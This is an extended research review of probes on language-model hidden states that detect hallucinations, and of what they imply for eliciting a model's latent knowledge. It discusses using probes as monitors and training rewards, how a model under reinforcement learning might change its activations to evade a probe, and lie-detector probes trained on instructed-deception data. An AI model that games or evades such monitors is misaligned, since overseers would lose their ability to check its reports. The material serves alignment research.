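After 2023, researchers proposed increasingly elaborate detectors, some of which track how activations change from layer to layer. Lee and colleagues compared many of them on the same hidden states, using three models of about 7 billion parameters and three datasets of prewritten right and wrong answers. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights averaged an AUROC of 0.952, and none of the twelve more complex designs they built for comparison beat it. A neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's scored 0.919. CCS, which needs no labels, scored only 0.537, although Lee and colleagues note that several methods did worse under these conditions than in their original papers.

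Most of the signal lay along the difference-of-means direction, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.834. When Lee and colleagues removed this direction from the hidden states, the AUROC fell to 0.499. Strengthening it in Qwen2.5-7B made the model less truthful on TruthfulQA, and removing it made the model more truthful. Averaging the predictions of probes from the five best layers raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.954, and took about 35 seconds of extra computation for 5,000 examples. Lee and colleagues released their code.

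A simple probe was enough for each dataset, which is encouraging for ELK because such a probe has little capacity to work out for itself what an overseer would say. But the result comes from text that the models had not written, and the direction differed between datasets, so no single direction worked for all of them. The average cosine between these directions was about 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

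Obeso and colleagues also began with a linear probe, which scores every token as the model generates it. Their labels cover whole phrases, but an error may lie in a single token. If "born in 2002" has the wrong year, the label also marks "born" as wrong. They combined two losses to address this. One compares each token's score with the label, and the other compares only the highest score in the phrase with the label. Suppose the probe scores the three words 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. With a label of 1, which marks an error, the token losses are about 2.3, 1.6 and 0.1, so the first loss penalizes the low score for "born". The second loss is only 0.1, because one high score is enough. If the phrase were correct, the second loss would be 2.3, because every token should then have a low score. Training starts with the first loss, which gives the probe more to learn from, and gradually shifts to the second.

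They also fitted a version that adjusts the language model itself through LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The uncertainty column shows the best score from three methods that use word probabilities or repeated sampling.

| Test set | Best uncertainty method | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
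| HealthBench, medical answers | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The TriviaQA scores are much higher than the 0.762 that Mrykhin and Malykh reported for a linear probe on another model. This may be partly because Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, which removes borderline cases. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a simple measure of uncertainty about the next token did slightly better on TriviaQA than the linear probe, 0.94 against 0.92. Probes had their clearest advantage on long answers. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025), Han and colleagues also fitted probes to long text, on models with up to 405 billion parameters.

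The LoRA version can damage the model. Without a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities, the adjusted Llama-3.1-8B won only 36% of comparisons against the original, as judged by GPT-4.1, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding the penalty restored both with almost no loss in detection performance. Anyone training a model and a readout together could use the same penalty.

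A probe with a good AUROC can still be one that few people would want to use. On LongFact, the best probe caught 72% of hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. Obeso and colleagues also had Llama-3.3-70B stop and decline to answer whenever the probe's score for a token passed 0.5. For every 1,000 questions in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the model got 212 right and 549 wrong without the probe, compared with 96 right and 95 wrong with it. The probe removed more than four fifths of the wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones, and Obeso and colleagues concluded that it was not ready for practical use.

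Their probes also detected errors in other models' text almost as well as in text from the model they were fitted on, with AUROCs typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. One detector can therefore serve many models, but for ELK this result is a reason for caution. A detector given only the finished text has no access to information the writing model had but left out, so much of the signal must come from what any competent reader can tell about the text. All the probes also did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state correct facts that a smaller detector lacks and therefore can't recognize as correct. A small monitor checking a large model is in much the same position as ARC's overseers.

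*FacLens* (2025) is even further from reading beliefs. Its probe uses only the model's hidden states for the question to predict whether the answer will be wrong, and it also transfers between models. The probe can't be evaluating an answer, because the model hasn't produced one yet. It presumably detects something like how obscure or difficult the question is, which can predict errors well but doesn't show an overseer which answer the model believes.

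### Probes as training rewards

A probe's score can also be used to train a model, as Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did in *Features as Rewards* at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. To reward factual accuracy, developers would normally need a person or a strong model with a search engine to check every claim in every output. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro check only a limited number of Gemma-3-12B's answers to LongFact++ prompts, then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts.

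The system has four steps:

1. One probe finds factual claims in Gemma's answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is a hallucination.
2. When that probability is high, the system asks Gemma, in a separate context, whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and Gemma writes the new wording.
3. A third probe grades retractions and a fourth grades corrections. The reward is the relevant grade multiplied by Gemma's own ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic.
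4. Reinforcement learning updates Gemma according to the reward.

Gemma produced 58% fewer hallucinations with the whole system running, including a step that picks the best of 32 attempted corrections. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from Gemma hallucinating less after training. Another 13 came from repairing individual errors, and 35 came from inserting the repairs into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. According to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's post accompanying the paper, inserting repairs reduced hallucinations by 24.9 points even with the untrained Gemma. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the probes as monitors rather than from the training.

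The cost advantage is clearer. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818, compared with about $344,000 if Gemini had checked everything. The post gives a lower cost of roughly $2,500 for about 360 steps. These figures appear to leave out the labels Gemini supplied for fitting the probes, which developers would need to pay for once for each new task.

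This experiment also resembles the SmartVault more closely than an ordinary detection benchmark does, because reinforcement learning puts pressure on the probe, much as the search for high-scoring plans does in the vault. Gemma could learn to be accurate, or to change its activations so that the probe no longer detects errors. Prasad and colleagues prevented the latter by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it reads the new model's text. Training can therefore affect the probes' scores only by changing that text.

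The trained model could still find wording that the frozen copy's probes overrate, but there is little sign of this in the results. Gemini, which graded the final answers, found fewer hallucinations. The trained model made almost exactly as many factual claims per answer, 63.4 against 63.6 before training, so it had not improved its score by saying less. The reward probes also picked equally good corrections when they ran on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's. This is encouraging evidence for ELK that a probe can remain useful under optimization, at least for a few hundred steps. Prasad and colleagues say that longer training might change the outcome. They also graded the final answers with the same prompts and tools that had produced the training labels. They audited samples by hand, but if Gemini consistently accepted some kind of false claim, the probes would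 learn to accept it, training would reward it, and the final evaluation would count it as correct.

### What alignment researchers reused

Azaria and Mitchell's collection of true and false statements is the most widely reused product of this work and one of the oldest. Researchers who study lying still use it because making a model lie requires statements whose truth is not in doubt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compares eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception. The developers of two of those probes used true scientific statements from the collection. They put each statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, and looked for the difference in the activations. The paper's new probe also uses some of the collection's statements, about the symbols of chemical elements.

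Azaria and Mitchell's statements reached other projects through Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying replies from four open models. In one part of it, a user asks whether one of the statements is true, and the model has instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), a study of what auditors need to test AI systems, fits lie probes on these replies, using about 450 statements per model and 6 to 12 replies per statement. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, draws 1,510 examples from the same part of the benchmark.

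This reuse is documented, but the researchers essentially took only Azaria and Mitchell's collection of simple statements labelled true or false. They added the instructions to lie, generated new replies and fitted new probes. Without that collection, other simple statements would probably have worked, since another of the eight probes already uses Marks and Tegmark's sentences about cities and Spanish translations for the same purpose.

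The remaining five came from data that honesty and deception researchers made for the purpose. One set has almost 130,000 truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompts. Another probe comes from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answers "yes" and "no". None of the eight is a hallucination detector reused unchanged. *Did you lie?* (2026) builds a test of lie detectors from TriviaQA, which hallucination researchers also use often, but TriviaQA dates from 2017 and both groups simply found it useful.

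Goodfire's work is a clearer case of direct reuse. Obeso and colleagues shared an early version of LongFact++ with the company, whose researchers used it to fit their probes and train Gemma. A dataset from hallucination detection thus made possible a new experiment on supervising models through their activations. The experiment is of direct interest to alignment researchers, although its task was still hallucination.

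Hallucination researchers also borrowed methods from safety research. Obeso and colleagues shifted gradually from one loss to the other during training, a technique they took from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Prasad and colleagues used probes that weight tokens before combining them, a design they took from recent work on monitoring models.

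The best-documented tool here, the entity detector from Obeso and colleagues, came partly from the AI safety community. Two of the researchers did their work in MATS, a program that trains researchers in AI alignment, governance and security, and MATS lists the paper among its alumni's research. The Long-Term Future Fund supported those two, and Anthropic's fellowship program supported a third, so safety funders evidently considered hallucination detection worth paying for. Because some of the same people belong to both fields, the tool is only weak evidence that an independent mainstream field did the safety community's work for it.

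### Hallucination as a testbed

Goodfire argues most explicitly that a method that works on hallucination will probably transfer to other "open-ended" tasks, meaning those where checking the truth is "either too expensive or infeasible". Its reason is that hallucination is a difficult example of such a task and many people are already trying to solve it. Prasad and colleagues suggest reducing sycophancy and needlessly long code or reasoning as next steps.

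The definition combines two different problems, checking that is expensive and checking that is infeasible. Checking Gemma's claims was expensive, but Gemini did it for thousands of them, and the probes then reproduced its verdicts at about a ninetieth of the cost. ELK is about tasks where checking is infeasible, so there are no verdicts to reproduce, and making an existing judge cheaper does not address the central difficulty.

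The argument is more convincing for tasks that are merely expensive to label. To apply the method to sycophancy, for example, a developer could use questions with known answers and have a strong model label the conversations in which Gemma gave up a correct answer under pressure. The developer could then train new probes on those labels without transferring a probe fitted to another task, because the method isn't limited to factual claims.

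Where no labels exist, the fitted probe itself has to transfer, and the evidence that it can is mixed. The probes for invented entities did well on mathematics, which has no entities in the ordinary sense. On short answers, probes fitted on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below probes fitted on short ones. On long answers, probes fitted on short answers scored about 0.10 below probes fitted on long ones, however much data Obeso and colleagues gave them. Lee and colleagues found different directions for different datasets, and cite earlier work by Orgad and colleagues in which detectors failed to transfer to new datasets. All these tests moved probes between questions that the researchers could check, so they measured how well probes cope with a new subject or format, but ELK requires a probe that copes with questions its labellers would get wrong.

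Prasad and colleagues offer a reason to expect good generalization. They point out that a large reward model can learn many rules that fit limited data, and argue that a small probe on an existing model's activations can learn far fewer. This is much the same as the argument for simple readouts in the ELK debate, and it has the same problem. A model trained on web text may well represent how thoroughly the web covers a topic. Even a very simple probe could detect that coverage, and its output would agree with the judgments of a grader who relies on web search.

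Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on labels from Claude Sonnet 4. In an appendix, they checked the probes on 224 answers that both Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4 had labelled. A probe that had learned to imitate Sonnet's particular mistakes should agree better with Sonnet, but both probes agreed slightly better with Opus. The AUROC was 0.910 against Sonnet's labels and 0.923 against Opus's for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.933 and 0.941 for Llama-3.3-70B. Obeso and colleagues took this as a sign that Opus's labels may be more accurate. It also suggests that many of Sonnet's mistakes were unpredictable, so the probes could not copy them and ended up somewhat more accurate than the labels they were trained on. The differences are small, and the comparison cannot detect mistakes that both labellers make, such as rejecting a true fact because neither can find it on the web.

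## Whether probes reveal knowledge the model does not state

A model has unstated knowledge when it represents the right answer to a question but outputs a different one. Hallucination research comes closest to ELK when it studies these cases, though ELK adds the difficulty that the overseer does not know the right answer. Most hallucinations do not involve unstated knowledge, but if some do, a probe that finds the right answer in the model's representations does part of what ELK requires.

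Catching the error is not enough to show this, because the activations may contain only a sign that the model was guessing.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, made the best-known case that a model can encode the correct answer while repeatedly generating a wrong one. They found that information about correctness is concentrated in particular tokens, especially those that carry the answer itself. They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to select the one it scored as most likely to be correct. For some types of error, the selected answers were correct far more often than the model's own. These included questions to which the model usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one.

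Across all the TriviaQA questions, however, the probe's choices brought little or no improvement. The large gains come partly from the choice of questions. If the right answer appears in 3 of the 30 samples and one wrong answer fills most of the rest, taking the most frequent answer always fails, while picking a sample at random succeeds 10% of the time. On such questions, no other method can do worse than taking the most frequent answer, but on questions that the model usually gets right, another method easily can. The probe also chose only among answers that the model had generated, so the experiment concerns knowledge that the model sometimes states.

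### Why a probe can beat the model's own answer

A probe can be more accurate than the model's output without detecting an answer the model knows but does not state. The main explanations for this advantage predict different results when researchers compare the probe with other methods.

| Explanation | What the probe has picked up | What should remove its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Better calibration | Uncertainty that the output also reflects, but in distorted form | Correcting the output's probabilities |
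| Public features | How difficult or obscure the question is | A classifier that reads only the question, or a probe on another model |
| Unstated knowledge | The right answer | Neither of these, unless the other model also knows the answer |

A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined how much of the probes' lead comes from calibration, using two models that were already old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In their opening example, a model asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, while a linear probe gives that answer only a 0.1 chance of being correct. Some researchers had likened such cases to lying. Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were:

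- In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They kept this word from earlier work and did not claim that the models intended anything.
- In heterogeneity, the model and the probe do better on different groups of questions.

Only "deception" looks like unstated knowledge, and it was common in just one of the three datasets, CREAK, which contains true and false claims written by crowdworkers. The probe also made many errors on that dataset. The table gives the percentage of questions each method answered correctly.

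| Dataset | GPT2-XL output | GPT2-XL probe | GPT-J output | GPT-J probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-no questions | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ, science exam questions | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK, factual claims | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probes had their largest lead on CREAK, but the models' own answers there were barely better than guessing. The models may simply have handled the prompt badly. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template for each experiment and thought better ones probably existed, especially for CREAK.

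The probes were also trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. In four of the six cases, a weighted average of the model's and the probe's probabilities did better than the probe alone. On SciQ, this average raised GPT-J's accuracy to 90.5%. The output therefore contained useful information that the probe had missed, so the probe was not recovering a complete internal answer that the output had garbled.

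A bias towards one answer can also make knowledge look hidden when it is not. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when the right answer is yes and 0.7 when it is no. It will say "yes" every time and be right on half of a balanced test, but moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 would make every answer right. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) reports an example on a logic task. Adding a fixed offset, fitted without labels, to each candidate answer's score raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 33.3% to 57.5%. The same correction did nothing for two older Pythia models. A probe on the Qwen model might have seemed to uncover hidden knowledge that was already in its output scores. Burns and colleagues adjusted for this bias when they compared CCS with the models' outputs, so it is less likely to explain CCS's four-point lead.

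*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tests how much hidden states add to a classifier that already has all the useful signals in the output, using a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, so the output signals did not capture everything. In a second task, where the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. Hidden states alone predicted errors better on this task than on multiple choice, but simply knowing which identifier was involved gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen. A probe's score alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it reveals beyond the output.

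### Random and orthogonal probes

High accuracy also means less if almost any probe would achieve it. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, alignment researcher Fabien Roger tested linear probes with random, untrained weights. On some easy datasets, these probes averaged about 75% accuracy.

Random probes did well partly because Roger, like Burns and colleagues, scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, then kept the better result. A random probe that was wrong 75% of the time therefore counted as 75% accurate. But this rule alone would lift pure guessing only slightly above 50% on a large test. Random probes scored much higher because true and false examples lay far apart in activation space, and many directions partly separate them.

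Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Roger had used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90%. The 75% figure is therefore not a general baseline, but it shows that researchers need to measure the baseline instead of assuming it is 50%.

Roger also looked for alternatives to the direction that CCS found. After fitting one probe, Roger fitted a second with its direction constrained to be at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on up to 20. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, for example, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Roger credits the idea to Nora Belrose and notes that a counterpart for logistic regression, called INLP, already existed. Mainstream language researchers had developed INLP to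 remove information such as gender from a model's representations.

Roger concluded that it might be hard to tell which of these directions, or combination of them, represents the model's beliefs. Burns was not persuaded that there were many truth-like features. Different directions can give the same answers. Suppose every true statement has the activations (1, 1, ..., 1) and every false one (−1, −1, ..., −1). If 20 probes each read a different coordinate, their directions would be at right angles to one another, but every probe would separate true from false perfectly, so they would agree about every statement.

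Roger found that removing the difference-of-means direction reduced both CCS and supervised probes to chance accuracy. Burns took this as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature. However, a commenter showed that artificial data with two separately informative dimensions can behave the same way, so the result does not settle whether there is only one. The important question for ELK is whether the 20 probes would disagree about a statement that people misjudge, such as a claim that the diamond is safe when a convincing fake has replaced it. Roger's datasets had no such statements.

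### What the question gives away

Random probes do not test for public features, such as the obscurity that *FacLens* probably detects. A classifier that sees only the question does.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a hidden-state probe with classifiers that use only features of the prompt. The strongest of these classifiers could use the question's category, which helped because the models' accuracy ranged from 62.2% in the easiest category to 19.5% in the hardest. The probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best prompt-only classifier across all questions, but 2.5 points worse on the obscure ones. Both differences were smaller than the variation between test splits. Hidden states may help more in larger models, but here they did not predict correctness reliably better than features of the prompt.

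*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding check. It trained probes on the same labels to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. One probe read the target's own hidden states as it processed the question, while others read the hidden states of a different model given the same question. If the target has private information about whether it will succeed, its own probe should do better.

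Their three main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM1K and MATH). They also fitted probes to an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search and does not write answers. The probes read the last token of the question at every fifth layer, before the target model had written anything.

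On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave little or no advantage in predicting its success. Probes on other models' hidden states did as well for all three target models in mathematics and for two of the three on factual questions. The exception was Gemma, but its hidden states were also usually the best at predicting the other models' success, so they may just have represented the questions better.

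Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a real difference. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe on Gemma could predict Llama's success fairly well by predicting Gemma's own. To remove this shortcut, they tested the already fitted probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not refit the probes on these questions because the two models' labels are exact opposites there, and a probe could score well by predicting one model's success and reversing that prediction for the other.

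On these questions, each model's own probe did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset but had no advantage in mathematics. The paper's figure of about 5% for the factual advantage is a share of the gap between the best other model's AUROC and a perfect 1, so the difference in AUROC is smaller. The next table shows the differences in a version of the test that adds a fourth model, Qwen3-32B. Positive numbers favor the model's own hidden states, and asterisks mark statistical significance.

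| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022* | +0.015* | −0.009 |

These figures are averages over layers. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network. At the best layer it reached 0.081, for Gemma on TriviaQA. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the signal comes from retrieving facts from memory, which differs between models, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which any competent model can represent.

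Even the successful probes were weak on these questions. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the layer-averaged advantage of 0.034 was 6.8% of the remaining distance to 1, so the best other model's AUROC must have been about 0.50 and that of Gemma's own probe about 0.53. Ashuach and colleagues attribute the substantial drop in scores to the models' uncertainty about such questions. The test also handicaps the other models, because any information they have about their own success is now misleading. A gap is still evidence that models hold some private information, since purely public features would give no model an advantage, but its size may overstate how much the target's own activations reveal.

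Much of the signal came from the question's vocabulary. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes on the target's activations kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing on the factual datasets, and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K, they did no better than chance. The nouns in GSM1K's grade-school word problems don't indicate how hard a problem is the way a word like "eigenvalue" does.

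Earlier mainstream work had raised the same suspicion. Ashuach and colleagues cite a study by Seo and colleagues that traced much of the accuracy of correctness probes to superficial patterns in the questions, and one by Xiao and colleagues in which predictors shared across models did about as well as probes made for each model. Alignment researchers can run both kinds of check on any probe they think reads a model's beliefs, so in this case hallucination research did supply a sound way to test an ELK method.

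*Masked by Consensus* tests whether a model has information about its own chances of answering correctly that similar models lack. ELK, however, needs a comparison with something that knows only as much as the overseer, such as a much weaker model. Two equally capable AIs might both work out that someone had tampered with the vault's camera, and a probe on either could then detect the tampering even though their overseers could not. A model could also have private information without knowing the answer, for example if it senses that it has no memory of a book's author.

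### Ranking answers to the same question

An obscure question is equally obscure whichever answer one gives to it, so a score based only on the question's difficulty cannot rank its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built their definition of knowledge on this. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one. The model's knowledge according to a scoring method S is

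K = (pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (all pairs).

S can be external, using only the model's output probabilities, or internal, using its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal S gives a higher average K than every external S, by a statistically significant margin.

"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the study sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and used another model to mark each answer right or wrong. It trained a linear probe on the model's internal activations, using 2,000 other questions. One test question asked Gemma to name the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine.

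| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "correct" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma's probability of writing each answer ranks the correct one higher in three pairs, so K is 0.375. Scoring the answers by asking Gemma whether each is correct gets five pairs right, and the probe gets all eight right. But with a threshold of 0.5, the probe would have rejected both correct answers, so a probe that ranks answers well within a question may still be a poor hallucination detector.

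The probe had a higher average K than any external method for all three models and all four kinds of fact, with an average relative lead of 40%. The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Asking the model to check each answer was always the best external method, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. Some knowledge that seems hidden when one reads a model's answers can therefore be elicited by asking the model to check them.

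For 7.2% of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added the one from the answer key, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. This is unlikely to be luck, since the spouse questions averaged more than 200 wrong candidates each. The probe's training might explain some of it. Every correct answer in the training data matched the key's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which produces more unusual text. The probe may partly have learned to prefer names written as they are in the key, which would favor the added answer.

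Someone also had to know the correct answer to add it to the list. When it wasn't added, choosing the sampled answer the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the one with the highest output probability gave 22.3%. When the correct answer was always on the list, the probe's accuracy was 32.0%. Needing to know the answer matters less in the vault example, because an overseer can list both possible answers to "Is the diamond still there?" without knowing which is true.

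A probe's lead can also disappear with a better comparison. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, an early version of their paper, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from the difference of means between right and wrong answers to 50 labelled questions. On Gemma-2-2B, this direction picked the right answer to 66.5% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge, compared with 44.4% for choosing the answer whose text the model gave the highest probability. The current version, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, reports that the direction does worse than the model's output on three knowledge benchmarks and better only on TruthfulQA.

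One would most expect to find unstated knowledge on TruthfulQA, because it asks about popular misconceptions. In the early text, the direction scored 72% to 81% on it, against 29% to 40% for text probability. But Armstrong and colleagues fitted this direction on TruthfulQA questions. The correct answers often deny a popular claim or express caution, so the direction could reflect that style. Directions fitted on ordinary factual questions did not carry over to TruthfulQA, and in two of the three models compared, they were nearly at right angles to the TruthfulQA direction. One would expect more overlap if the model had a single representation of what is true.

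*Revealing economic facts* (2025) tests a wider range of models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Linear models fitted on hidden states, with only a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the language models' written answers did, especially for less common statistics. One version used no labels for the target statistic and learned from other statistics instead, which is closer to ELK than fitting on the target's own labels. However, a regression can combine related facts, such as a region's industries and wealth, into an estimate that the language model never formed. In that case, the activations would contain only the related facts, which falls short of what the predictor in the SmartVault knows about the diamond.

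Of these results, the rankings by Gekhman and colleagues are the best evidence for unstated knowledge, because neither calibration nor question difficulty can easily explain them. The rankings could still partly reflect self-judgement, the model's own assessment of each answer, which a probe may detect more accurately than a prompt does. Gekhman and colleagues also did not run probes on other models. Repeating their test with a weaker model reading the same questions and answers would show how much of the ranking a less knowledgeable overseer could have produced. The test would still depend on an answer key, unlike experiments on models trained to misreport, where the researchers know in advance what the model is concealing.

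## Whether a probe reads truth or the model's own endorsement

A probe trained on correctness labels may pick up the model's own assessment of an answer, other properties that correct answers tend to share, or a mixture of these. The model usually endorses correct answers when asked and has usually recalled them instead of guessing, and people mentioned in the text would often agree with them.

| What a high score may mean | A case where this differs from correctness |
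|---|---|
| The answer is objectively correct | None |
| The model judges the answer to be correct | A model multiplies 14 by 14, gets 197 and says it believes the answer |
| The model recalled something about the subject | A model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago gives it as Obama's birthplace |
| Somebody in the text holds this opinion | A prompt says that Alice thinks a hostile movie review is positive |

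ELK aims to elicit what the model knows, which is slightly different from each of these. Objective correctness is the wrong target because a direct translator should report what the model believes even when the model is honestly mistaken. Self-judgement is closer, but it is what the model says about its answer, which may differ from what it knows. Recall concerns where an answer came from, and reporting somebody's opinion is what a human simulator does.

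### Right answers that the model rejects

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, built conflict cases to separate objective correctness from self-judgement. The study used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two kinds of question. Some were math problems with numeric answers, and others asked which actor played a certain character in a movie. Lu prepared the data in four steps:

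1. The model answers each question eight times. Lu keeps the questions that it got right at least once and wrong at least once, and picks one right and one wrong answer at random.
2. In a separate turn, Lu asks the model whether it believes the answer is correct, and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".
3. Lu keeps the pair only if the model is confident about both answers, with a probability of "Yes" of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3.
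4. Lu records the hidden state at the last token of each answer, without the later question about belief.

In the paper's example, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197, then gives a probability of 0.86 that this is correct. This wrong but endorsed answer is type C in the next table. A score that tracks correctness should rank type B (right but rejected) above type C, while a score that tracks self-judgement should rank C above B. Types A (right and endorsed) and D (wrong and rejected) can't distinguish the two kinds of score, because both kinds should be high for A and low for D.

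Lu's simplest probe is a difference-of-means direction, w, fitted only to correctness labels. A small example shows how the model's self-judgement can still enter this direction. The counts below are Lu's, for the 2,307 pairs of math answers that the study kept for Qwen2.5-7B, but the activations are invented. The first number in each activation is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the second is 3 for an endorsed answer and −3 for a rejected one.

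| Type | Answer to 14 × 14 | Self-judgement | Answers of this type | Invented activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 196 | Endorsed | 2,139 | (1, 3) | 5.3 |
| B | 196 | Rejected | 168 | (1, −3) | −1.3 |
| C | 197 | Endorsed | 1,719 | (−1, 3) | 1.3 |
| D | 197 | Rejected | 588 | (−1, −3) | −5.3 |

Among these answers, Qwen endorsed 93% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones. The average activation is therefore about (1, 2.6) for right answers and (−1, 1.5) for wrong ones, which makes w about (2, 1.1). The endorsed 197 scores 2 × (−1) + 1.1 × 3 = 1.3, while the rejected 196 scores 2 × 1 + 1.1 × (−3) = −1.3. Although the fitting used no self-judgements, w still includes endorsement because the model endorses right answers more often. The ranking also depends on endorsement moving these invented activations three times as far as correctness does. If both moved them equally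 far, the rejected 196 would score higher.

In the real models, the directions tracked endorsement more than correctness. Lu fitted each direction on one kind of question and tested it on conflict cases from the other kind of question. The next table gives the chance that the direction ranked a wrong but endorsed answer above a right but rejected one, averaged over the middle and later layers. A direction that tracked correctness would score below 0.5.

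| Model | Fitted on math, tested on movies | Fitted on movies, tested on math |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.722 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.567 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.721 | 0.788 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.874 | 0.686 |

All eight figures are significantly above 0.5. Lu then used the self-judgements to try to separate the two signals. With μ for the average hidden state of each type, the two directions are

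correctness: ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

self-judgement: ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)].

Each formula compares answers that differ in one respect and match in the other. In the invented example, the formulas give (2, 0) and (0, 6), a perfect separation. In the models, the self-judgement direction predicted self-judgement on the conflict cases better than chance in all eight transfers, with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction had AUROCs of only 0.167 to 0.441 for predicting correctness, so it still tended to score the wrong but endorsed answers higher. The pattern was the same on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA, which Lu did not use for fitting. Neither answer length nor the probability the model assigned to its own wording explained the pattern.

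Even when Lu fitted and tested the correctness direction on the same kind of question, it pointed the wrong way in seven of eight cases. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on math, where the AUROC was 0.693. That model evidently has a usable signal of mathematical correctness, but the direction did not carry over to movie questions.

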